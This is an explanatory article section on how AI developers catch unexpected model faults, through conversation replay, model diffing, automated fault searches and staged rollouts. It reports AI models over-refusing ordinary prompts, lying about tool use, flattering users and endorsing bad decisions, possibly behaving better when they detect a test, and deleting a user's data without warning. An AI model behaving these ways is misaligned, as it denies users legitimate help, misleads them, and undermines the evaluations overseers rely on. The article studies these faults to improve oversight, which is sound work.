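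### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests a new model by having it rewrite an older model's replies in recent conversations. It also uses these tests to forecast how often each kind of misbehavior will occur after release, then repeats the measurement on real traffic. OpenAI published a first account of such tests in December 2025. The fuller study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI covers about 1.3 million conversations and includes the failed calculator hacking forecast.

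Replay's main advantage over ordinary tests is that users' real messages are more varied than any list an engineer would write. On OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, none of the GPT-5 models compared produced disallowed extremist content. On real traffic, the rate of such content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Replay predicted the direction of all three changes. Across the nine types of disallowed content that both methods covered, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

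Replayed conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real use. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test. A model that behaves better when it detects a test should therefore be less likely to change its behavior in a replay.

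The forecasts of exact rates were often useful, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some were badly wrong. The table gives GPT-5.4's forecast and actual rates per 100,000 replies for four of the 20 behaviors.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
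| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

A much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, did about as well as replay overall. Replay was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most, although a company learns which ones they are only after release.

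Williams and colleagues registered their predictions before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the real results, they revised the predictions because they had improved the simulation. To find out how much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live service, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the rates with those in real use. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

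Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions can change files or send messages. OpenAI has another model simulate the results of those actions, using the original conversation and a copy of the code. When a judge was shown one real and one simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

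Replay would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few thousand real messages and asked a judge which replies praised the user without good reason. The flattery was common enough for users to notice within hours, so even a small replay should have contained many examples. Replay could still have missed it, though. The emotional reliance forecast concerned a closely related behavior and predicted a small fall, but the rate more than doubled. Staff could also have counted "goblin" in the replayed answers, but judges looking for misbehavior would have had no reason to mark the word.

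### Looking for faults that nobody has named

An ordinary evaluation, made up of prompts and a scoring rule, can miss an unexpected fault because no prompt brings it out or because the scoring rule ignores it. For example, a correct proof that mentions a goblin gets full marks on a mathematics test, and adding more problems would not change that. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about differences between versions of a model, which standard tests miss unless they were designed to look for them.

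Researchers can also compare two versions of a model directly and describe how they differ. In the simpler approach, a language model reads answers from both versions and writes descriptions such as "the new version praises the user more". Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and looks for features that differ. Kempf and colleagues found that the two approaches performed about equally well, but that the simpler one usually described more abstract differences.

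This suggests that automated comparison is better at detecting GPT-4o's flattery than the goblins. More praise is an abstract difference that shows up in many answers, so the method would probably have reported it before release. OpenAI might still have released the model, because it wanted a more intuitive personality and could have read the report as good news. If "goblin" appeared in only a few of every 100,000 answers, a model reading a thousand pairs would almost certainly miss it.

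A related method, the crosscoder, compares two models by learning one set of features for both, and can do so even when their architectures differ. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents crosscoders as only a first step in finding "unknown unknowns", because other tests have to confirm the differences they find.

Some audits search for situations where a model misbehaves. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a tool that starts with a description of a fault, such as contradicting the user without reason. It writes prompts by combining features such as "asks for a yes-or-no answer" and "concerns physics". It then scores the model's replies and uses the features behind the worst ones more often in the next round.

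SURF found odd failures in widely used models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. In each search for unnecessary refusals, the team examined the 75 worst replies. All of them were real failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% were for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the search found such refusals and are only weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use. The failures usually persisted when the team reworded the prompts.

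SURF can find unexpected prompts that trigger a fault, but someone still has to describe the fault. Given a description such as "endorses a bad decision", it would probably have found examples in GPT-4o quickly, but nobody would have thought to describe a fault involving goblins. A second tool from the same team, TURF, traces failures to patterns in the training data. The team could use it on Tülu 3 because the model's developers had released all of its training data.

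A program can find changes in word use without such a description by giving two versions the same prompts and counting, for every word, how many answers contain it. Detecting a change in a rare word takes many answers. Suppose "goblin" appears in 1 of every 100,000 answers and its use then rises by 175%, the increase OpenAI measured after the launch of GPT-5.1. In a million answers from each version, the expected counts are 10 and about 28. With 50,000 words to check, chance alone could produce roughly a hundred differences as striking as this one. In ten million answers from each version, the expected counts are 100 and 275, a gap far too large for chance to explain even with so many words.

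Sampling more answers removes the chance results but leaves many real differences that don't matter, such as an adverb the model now uses more often. An automatic count would probably have put "goblin" on the list in time, but it might not have changed anything, because OpenAI's staff learned of the rise in November 2025 and were not especially alarmed. A list that also identified the reward favoring each word would have been more useful, because staff would have known what to switch off. For GPT-4o, a word count might have detected an increase in superlatives, but praise doesn't depend on any one word.

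AI judges can also read conversations after a model's release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) asked models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to decide whether the chatbot was responsible. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, which was harmless once but annoying when repeated.

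This approach seems poorly suited to GPT-4o's flattery, which often improved the user's mood. It might have found users whom the flattery irritated, but not those who welcomed praise for a dangerous decision. Sheahan also reports that OpenAI's o1 model was not capable enough for this kind of audit. GPT-5, the best judge in her comparison, came out four months after the GPT-4o update.

### Releasing slowly and rolling back fast

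Since all these forecasts can fail, a company may do better to accept some surprises and limit their effects. It can give a new version to a small share of users, watch for problems and keep the old version ready to restore. Gradual release exposes the model to situations that testers did not imagine, and the company does not need a theory of how the changes interact.

A hypothetical example shows how a limited release can reduce the number of users affected by a fault. The fault affects one answer in 10,000, each time for a different user. The company recognizes it only after 200 users have been affected, then takes three days to withdraw the model. With 100 million answers a day, a full release affects the first 200 users in about half an hour and another 30,000 during the withdrawal, for a total of 30,200. If the new model gives only 1% of the answers, the first 200 users are affected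 over two days and another 300 during the withdrawal, for a total of about 500.

Making the first group smaller reduces the 300 but not the 200, because the company needs 200 cases to notice the fault. That many cases may be acceptable if the fault is an unwanted goblin, but it is too many if the fault leads people to stop taking medication, so the company has to find that kind of fault some other way.

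The example also assumes that affected users complain. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was already a small release, and the results were favorable because users liked the model. Running that test longer or on more users with the same measurements would probably not have revealed the problem. A slower rollout with staff reading conversations might have revealed it, and would have exposed fewer people. Releasing first and correcting later was reasonable for the goblins, since the habit was harmless. But withdrawing GPT-5.4 would not have removed the habit from GPT-5.5, which was already in training.

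Failures found this way can still improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long-running tasks after incidents with it, then turned the failures into new evaluations. OpenAI says improvement on those evaluations led to safer behavior in real use.

That may be too late for the people affected first. Sheahan describes a conversation in which a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT didn't suggest a backup and wrote a macro that deleted entire rows. The AI judge could identify the mistake only because the user later reported that all their data was gone.
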